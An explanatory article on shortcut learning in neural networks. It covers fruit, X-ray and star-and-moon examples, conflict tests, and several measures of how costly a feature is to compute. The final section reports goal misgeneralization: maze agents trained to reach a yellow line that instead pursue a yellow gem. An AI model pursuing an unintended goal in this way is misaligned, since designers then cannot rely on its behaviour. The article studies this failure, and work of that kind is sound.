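# Why neural networks learn easy-to-compute features instead of the intended ones

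## Features, training signals and proxies

There is usually more than one way for a neural network to get the right answers on its training examples. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network trained to detect cows can score well by detecting grass. When several properties of the data predict the answer about equally well, networks tend to rely on the one that is easiest to compute and neglect a harder one that the designer cared about. Researchers call the resulting failures *shortcut learning*. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to compute simple functions when complex ones would also fit the data.

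This problem in machine learning theory has consequences in medicine and elsewhere, because a network that relies on the wrong property stops working when circumstances change. In AI safety, reliance on the wrong property is also one proposed explanation of why a system trained on an imperfect objective might pursue something its designers did not want.

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. An image classifier takes a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel and outputs a probability for each possible answer. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained such a network on chest X-rays. It took images of 224 by 224 pixels and had 6,963,081 parameters, too many to set by hand.

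Training sets the network's parameters. It needs examples labeled with the right answer and a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The X-ray study uses a common one, the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives probability p to the correct label of an image, the loss on that image is −ln p. This is 0 when p is 1 and about 0.69 when the network splits its probability evenly between two labels, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the average loss, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training repeats the step many times.

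The designer's intentions affect this procedure only through the choice of network, examples and labels. When a system learns by acting and receiving a score, rewards take the place of labels. Labels and rewards are both called the *training signal*.

A *feature* is a function of the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) defines it as any function from the space of inputs to the real numbers, so both the average redness of an image and the output of a perfect apple detector are features. Vision researchers often use "cue" for a property of the object itself, such as its colour or shape.

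### Apples and limes

Suppose a network must tell apples from limes in 10,000 photographs, half of each, all correctly labelled. Of the 5,000 apples, 4,800 are red and 200 are green. Every lime is green. A rule based only on average colour, with red labelled "apple" and green labelled "lime", is correct for 4,800 apples and 5,000 limes, or 98% of the photographs. A rule based on the type of object is correct for 100%.

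Those percentages measure the *predictivity* of the two features, which is how often each, used alone, gives the right label on the training data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes predictivity from *availability*, which is how readily a network extracts and uses a feature. Object type is slightly more predictive here, but average colour takes much less computation by any measure, because computing it requires little more than adding up pixel values, while recognising an apple requires handling changes in light and angle. The designer wants the network's answers to depend on object type, so that is the *intended feature*. Colour is a *proxy feature* because it predicts the label in these photographs but would not do so everywhere.

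The loss is only slightly lower for a network that recognises the fruit than for one that uses only colour. On a green photograph, the best a colour-only network can do is give "lime" a probability of 5,000/5,200, or about 96%. Its average loss over the whole set is then about 0.085, compared with 0.69 for a network that guesses evenly and 0 for one that always recognises the fruit. Using colour alone therefore removes about 88% of the loss from guessing evenly. Roughly three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 200 green apples.

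### What held-out data can and cannot show

The usual check on a trained network is to score it on examples set aside at random before training. This detects a network that has merely memorised its training examples. The check works because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, called the *training distribution*, but this also limits what it can find.

If the designer holds out another 1,000 photographs from the fruit source, about 20 of them will show green apples, and the colour rule will again score about 98%. A very different network, one that recognises fruit properly but fails on the blurriest 2% of pictures, will get the same score. A careful designer could notice that the colour rule's mistakes are all green apples, but only after thinking to sort the errors by colour. If the source had contained no green apples, both features would have scored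 100%, and the designer could not have used held-out photographs to tell them apart.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures from the same source, but when the researchers moved the objects to other positions, its performance fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by location. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data from the training source but fails on data that differ from it systematically.

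A held-out score estimates the average loss on future data from the training distribution, and many different functions can have nearly the same average loss. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They found that networks trained identically except for the random seed could have matching scores on held-out data but behave quite differently on tests designed to probe them.

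A *distribution shift* is a change in the source of the data, and it can expose the difference between the colour rule and a rule based on object type. Suppose the fruit classifier is used in a shop where half the apples are green. Out of 10,000 photographs, half of them of apples and half of limes, the colour rule now gets 2,500 apples and all 5,000 limes right, an accuracy of 75%. A rule based on object type is still 100% accurate.

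The X-ray network shows the same pattern in a real application. Zech and colleagues pooled images from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems. Ranking patients only by which of the two systems they came from gave 0.861. On images from a third system, in Indiana, the network reached 0.815.

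The study then varied the strength of the proxy. With equal pneumonia rates at both sites, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other site, the held-out AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Anyone choosing between the two networks by held-out score would have picked the one that did worse at a new hospital.

Unlike colour in the fruit example, the hospital in the pooled X-rays carries information about the label that the image of the lungs may not supply, so even an ideal predictor would use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, in which relying on the wrong feature improves predictions on the data. Some definitions of shortcut learning cover only cases like this. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, require the spurious feature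 to carry information about the target during training that the core feature does not. Colour does not meet that requirement, because object type already determines every label. The broader definition from the stars-and-moons paper includes both cases. The X-ray study is good evidence that a model can score well on held-out data while relying on a proxy, but weaker evidence that the model relied on the proxy because it was easy to compute.

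### The conflict test

A *conflict test* is a more direct way to find out which feature a network uses. The network is given an input for which the candidate features predict different labels. For a green apple, colour predicts "lime" and object type predicts "apple", so the network's answer indicates which feature it used.

| Rule | Training source | Half of apples green | Green apples only |
|---|---|---|---|
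| Average colour | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Object type | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Experimenters test a network on many photographs and report a proportion, because one photograph is little evidence. If a network answers "apple" to 30 green apples out of 100 and "lime" to the other 70, its answers matched object type 30% of the time. With more than two possible answers, some responses match neither feature, and the usual formula leaves them out. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives this formula for shape and texture as the number of answers that match shape divided by the number that match either shape or texture.

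That formula comes from the best-known conflict test, which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

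Researchers can also run conflict tests by editing real inputs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) took networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays and swapped the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. A marker typical of the COVID-positive images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The study also found that testing at a new hospital can fail to expose some proxies, such as the patient's position in the frame, because they hold in the outside data too and would still have helped the network there.

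Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that a conflict test shows which feature determines the network's answer when the two disagree, not how much the network relies on each when they agree, as they do in most ordinary images. A network that calls a green apple a lime may still have computed something about the apple's shape in its *representation* (the internal values it computes from the input), even if that information didn't determine its answer.

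The test images can also mislead. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the "texture" in cat-and-elephant images also includes colour and parts of the outline, and that a test comparing only two features overlooks any others. Real green apples present a milder version of this problem because they may be a different variety, with a different shape or shine. Digitally recolouring photographs of red apples would be a reasonable control.

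### Two gaps between the goal and the behaviour

So far the labels have been correct, and the only question was which feature the network would use to predict them. But labels are often a substitute for what the designer wants. The network's behaviour can then differ from the designer's goal either because the training signal differs from the goal or because the feature the network uses differs from the training signal.

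The signal usually differs from the goal because the goal is hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the examples of people who care about education but measure test scores, or care about health but measure step count. A proxy may leave out part of what matters, or it may be a different quantity that only correlates with the goal. People often choose a proxy because it is convenient. According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, people chose the h-index, which measures a scientist's research output using citation counts, largely because the data were available.

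A *proxy objective* is a training signal that stands in for the intended target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes a well-documented example from work by Obermeyer and colleagues. An algorithm for managing patients' care used future health-care cost as a proxy for how ill people were. Providers had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower need scores. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because cost was the wrong target.

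The gap between signal and feature has a different cause: gradient descent, rather than a person, selects the network's feature, and how much computation a feature takes affects which one it finds. Closing one gap does not close the other. Suppose the fruit designer saves money on labelling by taking each label from the shelf where the photograph was taken, and some apples are on the lime shelf. A network that reproduced those labels perfectly would be wrong about the misplaced apples. Correcting the labels would fix this, but the colour rule would still be 98% accurate.

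The designer uses what is easy to measure and the network uses what is easy to compute, and the two can differ. Measuring takes money, time and instruments, while computing takes operations on the network's input. A person can label a photograph of an apple at a glance, though recognising the apple takes the network more computation than relying on other features would. A hospital's billing records show exactly what a patient cost last year, yet predicting next year's bill from a medical chart may be difficult. A feature can also be easy for a network to compute but hard for people to identify. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from inpatient ones at Mount Sinai with 100% accuracy. The researchers saw why only after going through the images by hand and finding that the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans with black and white inverted.

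## What makes a feature cheap or expensive to compute

In the fruit example, average colour took less computation than object type by any measure, but the measures disagree about some other features. Researchers can measure the length of a program that computes the feature, the number of operations the program performs, the shape of the feature's boundary in the space of inputs, or how well a simple predictor predicts the feature. None of these is quite the same as how hard the feature is to learn by gradient descent, which matters most for what a trained network ends up using.

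### Average colour as one weighted sum

A 64-by-64 colour photograph has 4,096 pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue, so the network receives 12,288 numbers. The colour rule subtracts the average green value from the average red value and answers "apple" if the result is positive and "lime" otherwise. This result is a weighted sum of the inputs, with a weight of 1/4,096 for each red number, −1/4,096 for each green number and 0 for each blue number. A single unit of a neural network computes a weighted sum, so one unit is enough for the colour rule.

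No weighted sum of pixels can recognise a fruit by its outline. If one could, it would score every apple above some threshold and every lime below it. Averaging a black-on-white drawing of an apple with a white-on-black copy, pixel by pixel, gives a uniform grey square. The square's score is the average of the two drawings' scores, so it would be above the threshold. But two such drawings of a lime average to the same grey square, so its score would also have to be below the threshold, which is impossible.

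Networks get past this limit by computing many weighted sums and passing each through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The next layer takes weighted sums of the results, and so on.

### Description length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a string of bits x as K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is a fixed universal computer and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. For a feature, the program takes an input and returns the feature's value.

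A program that computes average colour fits in about 100 characters, or 800 bits. Nobody knows the shortest program for recognising apples, but it can be no longer than a trained network that recognises them. At 16 bits per parameter, a network as large as the X-ray classifier takes about 111 million bits. A much shorter program may exist, but no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

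The figure also depends on the programming language. Finzi and colleagues give the standard result that switching from one universal language to another changes K by at most a constant, which is the same for all objects but can be large. In a language with a built-in command for recognising apples, the program for object type would be as short as the one for average colour.

Because K is uncomputable, experimenters use stand-ins, which work best for Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. A function of n bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs, so listing its outputs in order gives a string of 2ⁿ bits, called its truth table. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) scores that string by its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is roughly the number of segments a compression algorithm needs when it can copy earlier parts of the string. *Deep learning generalizes because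 the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) uses this score too, and also counts the operations needed to write the function as a small OR of ANDs. Neither stand-in works directly on photographs, because 12,288 numbers with 256 possible values each give 2⁹⁸³⁰⁴ possible photographs, too many to list the outputs for.

### Circuit size, depth and running time

Description length leaves out how long the program takes to run. One way to measure this work is to build the function from AND, OR and NOT gates and count them, as *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) does. The *circuit size* of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. *Depth* is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which determines how long the computation takes if gates can work in parallel. *Running time* is the number of steps a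 program takes on an ordinary computer.

Computing average colour takes an ordinary computer about 8,000 additions to total the red and green values. A circuit can add the 4,096 red values in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 12 rounds while it totals the green values in parallel. If each value has 8 bits, the whole circuit takes fewer than a million gates. A network with seven million parameters does at least about seven million multiplications per image, each of which takes hundreds of gates, so a circuit that copied the network would have billions. That count is again only an upper limit on the gates needed to compute object type. When Jacot wrote, no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit did much better than brute-force search.

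Circuit size and description length differ most when a short program runs for a long time. A program that scrambles a number by a simple rule and repeats the rule a billion times takes only a few lines to write, but a circuit built directly from it contains a billion copies of the rule. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) shows the same effect by translating simple programs into neural networks, where each loop becomes a run of identical layers. The network grows with every repetition, but its description stays short because it only has to include the repeated layers once, along with the number of repetitions.

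Two theoretical results connect these measures to the size of a network's weights, and they differ in whether the network uses loops. Jacot studied residual networks, in which each layer has its own weights and adds its output to a running total. For functions that are hard enough to approximate, Jacot proved that a weighted sum of the sizes of the network's parameters gives loose upper and lower bounds on circuit size. Minimising that sum guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size, so if the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the resulting one could have about a million.

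*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight at a fixed precision. In these networks, the minimum total weight size needed to compute a function f is proportional to K(f) / log₂ K(f) when K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f, is large. The logarithm appears because a description of the network must include the position of each non-zero weight. Describing N such weights takes about N log₂ N bits, so a description of K bits corresponds to about K / log₂ K weights.

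Small weights are therefore enough to compute a function with a short program if the network can reuse its layers, or a function with a small circuit if it cannot. Both theorems concern the best possible weights. Musat notes that the connection holds only for global optima, which gradient descent may not reach.

### Linear pieces and frequency

A classifier's *decision boundary* is the surface that separates inputs it labels differently. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of flat pieces in a boundary that achieves the best accuracy possible with that feature. In the paper's simplest data, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 on a line and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a boundary with one piece separates them. In its "k-slab" data, the two classes occupy k alternating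 bands along the line, and separating them takes k − 1 pieces. The paper also gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A boundary close to a single flat piece separates them by colour and misclassifies only polar bears, whereas separating them by shape takes a more complicated boundary.

By this measure the colour rule scores 1, because it is one flat cut through a space of 12,288 dimensions. The outline rule scores more than 1, as the grey-square argument shows, but nobody has counted the pieces it needs. Paren (2026) points out in *Sometimes less is more* that the measure is hard to apply outside toy datasets. The measure also gives the same score to every feature that needs one cut, however faint that feature is in the data.

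Another approach treats a function as a sum of waves, using the Fourier transform. A low-frequency function changes slowly as the input changes, and a high-frequency function fluctuates over short distances. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, turn this into a single score by averaging the frequencies, each weighted by the strength of its wave:

C(f) = Σ k · f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k)

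where f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k.

A function's frequency describes how quickly its output changes across the space of possible images. It is easy to confuse with the fineness of a pattern within one image. For example, a detector for narrow stripes can be a weighted sum of pixel values, with alternating positive and negative weights. It responds to a fine pattern, but its output changes smoothly with the pixel values, so it is a low-frequency function.

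The colour score is also a low-frequency function, because changing one pixel's red value from minimum to maximum moves the score by only 1/4,096 of its range. Object type probably has a higher frequency. A green apple and a lime photographed in the same position may differ in only a few hundred pixels, so the correct answer has to change over a short distance between images.

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) used an indirect substitute for measuring frequency in its work on images of handwritten digits, because measuring it directly took too much computation even for images of 784 pixels. Frequency also overstates how much computation abrupt changes require. Converting the colour score into a yes-or-no answer creates a sharp step, which contains waves of every frequency, but the conversion takes only one comparison.

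### Reading a feature out of an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how well features can be predicted from an untrained image network. They showed images to a network with random weights and recorded the values in one of its upper layers. Keeping those weights fixed, they trained a single linear layer to predict a feature, such as the object's colour, from the recorded values. If the linear layer succeeds on new images, the network represents the feature in an easily usable form even before training.

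The images showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Seven values of each were used for training, so chance accuracy was 14.3%. The linear layer identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network. It was less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, and the order was the same in ResNet-50. When the networks were trained on data where two features predicted the label equally well, they came to represent the feature earlier in this order more strongly.

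In the fruit example, a linear layer reading from an untrained network would very likely predict average colour well, but do much worse at predicting object type when all the fruit is the same colour. This measure takes little compute and directly tests the network being studied. Its main weakness is that it gives the same score to any two features that the linear layer predicts at chance, even if the network could learn one in an hour of training and could never learn the other.

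Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, give a formal version that can distinguish between such cases. They define the *initial alignment* of a function f with a network as

INAL(f, NN) = max over units v of E[⟨f, NN⁽ᵛ⁾⟩²]

Here ⟨f, NN⁽ᵛ⁾⟩ is the average over inputs of f times the output of unit v, and E is the average over random initial weights. The formula computes each unit's expected squared correlation with the target before training and takes the largest value.

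They prove that gradient descent with a little added noise cannot learn the function efficiently if this alignment shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the number of input bits n grows. Specifically, once the input also contains enough irrelevant bits, no fully connected network of reasonable size does noticeably better than chance in a number of steps that grows as a power of n. The proof covers Boolean functions with uniformly random inputs. An experimenter can estimate the alignment from samples before training. A larger alignment makes some learning possible but does not guarantee that the network learns the whole function.

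### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define how much a limited observer can learn about one quantity from another. Their definition begins with a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones. A predictor f receives x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible value y. It can also make a prediction with no input, written ∅. Then

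H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

To measure how hard a feature is to compute, let X be the image and Y the value of the feature. The usable information is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any permitted predictor of Y can reach without seeing X, minus the lowest that any can reach when it sees X. If even very simple predictors get nearly all the information, the feature is easy to compute.

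When V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, which does not account for computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as its plain text does, since unlimited computation can recover one from the other. For a class of ordinary language-processing functions, the encrypted text has close to zero usable information, and decrypting it increases that amount. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it cannot increase Shannon's mutual information. If V contains linear predictors of a number, with fixed Gaussian noise, the usable information reduces to R² (the fraction of variance explained) multiplied by the total variance.

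The same reasoning applies to a network's internal representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about a label in such a highly nonlinear form that a simple predictor can use little of it.

Applied to the fruit photographs, the measure makes object type look easy to compute because colour predicts it so well. Let V be the linear predictors and Y the object type. Colour alone removes about 88% of the loss, so a linear predictor gets at least that share of the available information about object type without using the outline. To measure how hard object type is to compute without help from colour, an experimenter needs images in which the two are unrelated, such as photographs of green fruit only. Hermann and Lampinen avoided the problem by combining shapes, textures and colours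 independently.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, used usable information to score 10,000 features of a trained ResNet-50. They measured how well a linear predictor could read each feature z from each of the network's n layers, then subtracted the average from 1:

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z)

where f_ℓ(x) is the output of layer ℓ. If the information runs from 0 to 1, a feature that is fully readable at every layer scores 0, and one that appears only at the last of ten layers scores 0.9. The cheapest groups included detectors of sky, sea, lines and watermarks. Whiskers and insect legs were the most expensive.

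These scores are consistent with colour being less complex than object type, but they come from a network that has already been trained. Fel and colleagues found that the features most important to the network's answers became readable at earlier layers as training progressed. A low score can therefore be a result of the network's reliance on a feature as well as a cause of it. The method also overestimates the complexity of features if each layer doesn't make them as linearly readable as it can.

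### Availability is broader than cost

A feature's availability, meaning how readily a network picks it up, also depends on more than the amount of computation. Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could vary two other factors. *Amplification* is how strongly the feature appears in the input, which they set by multiplying the feature's value by a scaling factor α before adding it to the input. *Nesting* is how many layers of nonlinear transformation a network has to undo to recover the feature.

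Nesting increases the computation a feature requires, but amplification does not change it. Suppose the fruit fills the whole photograph in one dataset and only an 8 by 8 pixel square on a grey background in another. In the second dataset the fruit covers 1/64 of the image, so the difference in average colour between a red apple and a lime is also 1/64 as large. Colour is therefore less available, but computing the average still takes the same weighted sum of 12,288 numbers. An experiment that shows a preference for a large, bright feature over a small, faint one is therefore not by itself evidence of a preference for features that take less computation.

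### The parity of 20 hidden bits

Several of these measures give very different results for parity. In one example, each input is 40 random bits, and the feature depends on a secretly chosen set of 20 positions. The feature is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

The program is short, needing only 40 bits to mark which positions count and an instruction to add them up and report whether the total is odd. It is also fast, because it takes 19 two-bit operations, which a circuit can arrange in five rounds. The number of linear pieces is small too. The count of ones in the hidden positions runs from 0 to 20 and the answer alternates with each step, so there are 21 bands separated by 20 cuts. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that a two-layer network can represent a parity of k bits with k units, so 20 units are enough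 here.

Finding the 20 positions is the difficult part. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 positions from 40, and a nearly correct choice is no better than a bad one. Suppose a learner has found 19 of the positions and computes their parity. The missing bit is 1 half the time, and whenever it is, it reverses the answer, so the learner's accuracy is exactly 50%. For the same reason, the parity of any other subset, including any single bit, is uncorrelated with the label. An ordinary search, which improves a guess a little at a time, therefore has no small improvements to find.

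Fifty labelled examples are almost always enough to identify the right subset. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so after 50 the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is about 0.0001. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, finds the right subset in well under a second. It applies because each example is a linear equation in 40 unknowns, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. A few wrong labels are enough to make this method fail.

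Gradient descent cannot use that trick. Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound for labels that are wrong at a constant rate. If the parity depends on k hidden positions out of n, the number of computational steps on any architecture grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k. In their experiments, many kinds of network learned parities of two to four bits among 10 to 30, often after a long period with no visible progress. The largest of those problems has 27,405 candidate subsets, and the parity of 20 bits among 40 has about five million times as many.

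The initial alignment between an untrained unit and the correct parity is very small, so gradient descent has little signal to follow. Random initial weights are drawn the same way for every position, so the unit has the same expected squared correlation with each of the 1.4 × 10¹¹ candidate parities. If the unit's average squared output is 1, its squared correlations with the candidates sum to at most 1. The expected squared correlation with the correct parity is therefore at most about 7 × 10⁻¹², so a typical correlation is at most about 0.000003. Detecting a correlation that small above the random variation between examples would take on the order of 10¹¹ examples.

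Frequency is a good predictor here of what a network will learn, because flipping any one of the 20 bits reverses the output and no function of those bits can fluctuate faster. Description length is a poor predictor, and its computable stand-ins disagree with each other. The truth table has low Lempel-Ziv complexity because each doubling of its length either repeats or inverts what came before. Written as an OR of ANDs, however, the same function needs 524,288 terms, because every term has to specify all 20 bits.

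Usable information also fails here, but for a different reason. Its definition uses the best predictor in V, whether or not any training procedure could find it. Usable information is zero when V contains only linear predictors, but it rises to one bit, the maximum, once V includes networks with 20 units, because one of those networks computes the parity exactly.

Pseudorandom generators are a more extreme case. These are short, fast programs that expand a secret seed into a long string of bits. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers assume, no efficient algorithm without the seed can tell the output from random bits, so there is no shortcut like Gaussian elimination. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a useful measure of information has to depend on the observer's computing power. They propose *epiplexity*, the length of the model in the shortest description of a dataset that an observer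 with limited computation can use. They estimate it roughly as the area between the training loss curve and its final level. However, epiplexity measures the learnable structure in a whole dataset, not how much computation each feature requires.

### A random lookup table

A feature can be fast to evaluate even if its values are random. Suppose a coin toss assigns a 0 or 1 to each of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs, and the results are stored in a lookup table. A computer can evaluate this feature faster than almost any other, because it only has to use the input as an address and read one bit from memory.

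We can show by counting that almost all such tables have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs that are at least c bits shorter. So, as Finzi and colleagues explain, the chance that a random string can be compressed by c bits or more is below 2⁻ᶜ. For c = 10, that is less than one in a thousand, so nearly every table of this size needs a program of more than 1,048,566 bits, about a thousand times as long as the programs for average colour or parity.

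Here too, a shallow circuit can need many gates. A circuit can select the right entry using 20 layers of two-way switches. But a circuit is itself a description of the function, so by the same counting argument, nearly all of these tables need tens of thousands of gates.

The table's entries are independent of each other, so seeing some of them doesn't help a network predict the rest. To learn the whole table, it needs to see all of the million or so entries. Gradient descent can make steady progress, though, because a large enough network can memorise the entries it is shown, and each one it memorises lowers the loss. With parity, 50 examples contain all the necessary information, but gradient descent cannot extract it.

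| Feature | To describe | To run once | To learn by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | Under 1,000 bits | About 8,000 additions | Easy |
| Object type | Unknown, at most about 10⁸ bits | Unknown, millions of multiplications in known networks | Feasible with enough varied examples |
| Parity of 20 hidden bits among 40 | Under 1,000 bits | 19 operations | Extremely hard, with no partial progress |
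| Random table on 20 bits | About a million bits | One memory access | Gradual, but needs every entry |
| Simple rule repeated a billion times | Under 1,000 bits | A billion steps | Hard unless a shortcut exists |

Being easy to describe, easy to compute and easy to learn are separate properties of a feature. How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the training data, the input format and the learning algorithm. For example, Gaussian elimination learns parity functions from noiseless data far more easily than gradient descent does.

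### Whether the measures agree in practice

Paren reviews most of these definitions and argues that the differences between them are unlikely to matter much. In Paren's view, they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function, so they are likely to be highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions.

Teney and colleagues generated networks with two inputs and random weights, evaluated each on a grid of points, and scored the resulting functions by Fourier frequency, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate them, and by Lempel-Ziv compressibility. The scores were closely correlated. This is good evidence about the kind of function a small random network computes, but the sample could not include a 20-bit parity, because the networks had only two inputs. Even a sample of random networks with 20 inputs would be very unlikely to include one. Networks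 with different nonlinear functions also produced visibly distinct patterns that none of the scores captured.

Paren's experiments use parities in which half of the bits count, as in the 20-of-40 example. Within this family, all the measures give the same order, since a longer parity takes more bits to describe, more operations to run and more effort to learn. The size of the differences depends on the measure, because each extra pair of input bits adds about two bits to the description but multiplies the number of candidate subsets by almost four. The order reverses only between families. For example, a random table on four bits takes about as many bits to describe as a parity on 16 bits, but the table has only 16 entries and is easy to memorise, while the parity is much harder to learn.

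For visual features such as colour, texture and shape, Paren is probably right. Every measure that applies to both average colour and object type rates colour as simpler, and the feature scores from ResNet-50 follow a similar pattern. But exceptions also occur outside artificial puzzles. The last digit of a supermarket barcode is a check digit, which depends on all the other digits through a sum modulo 10, much as parity is a sum modulo 2. A telephone directory is close to a random lookup table. Networks that process codes or recall arbitrary facts routinely deal with features like these, and for such features the claim that networks prefer what is "simple" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure simplicity.

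## Why the cost of a feature depends on the task and the learner

Even under a single measure of simplicity, how hard a feature is to compute depends on the input, the learner, what the network has already computed, and how accurately the task requires the feature. For example, if we count operations, average colour takes about 8,000 additions when the program receives red, green and blue values, but no program can compute it from greyscale photographs.

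### The format of the input

One maze experiment seems to show a plain preference for colour over shape. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, which it saw as an image. They then ran a conflict test in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). If the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, this is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

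Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause by training over 1,000 agents and testing them on more than 10 million episodes. They first found that the original agent often could not see the red line it appeared to reject. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent, which leaves each square in the largest mazes two or three pixels wide. Shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time.

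They therefore redrew the objects in pure colours, with each of the three colour channels either fully on or fully off. They also used small mazes without dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. Agents heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

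Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many chose the line. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this, because the gem was still the only yellow object.

They propose that the agents were not detecting yellow. Pure yellow is full red, full green and no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the green values or only the red ones. A green line has the same green values as the yellow line from training.

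To test this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, where a yellow line appears only in the red and green channels. The agents divided roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line on black, so it should also choose a yellow gem over a red line. In a regression, each agent's preference between the green and red lines predicted its preference between the yellow gem and the red line with an R² of 0.56, so the choice of channel accounted for just over half the variance in what had looked like a preference for colour over shape.

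Some other results do not fit this explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears in only one color channel, so they expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half still chose each, and the researchers could not explain why.

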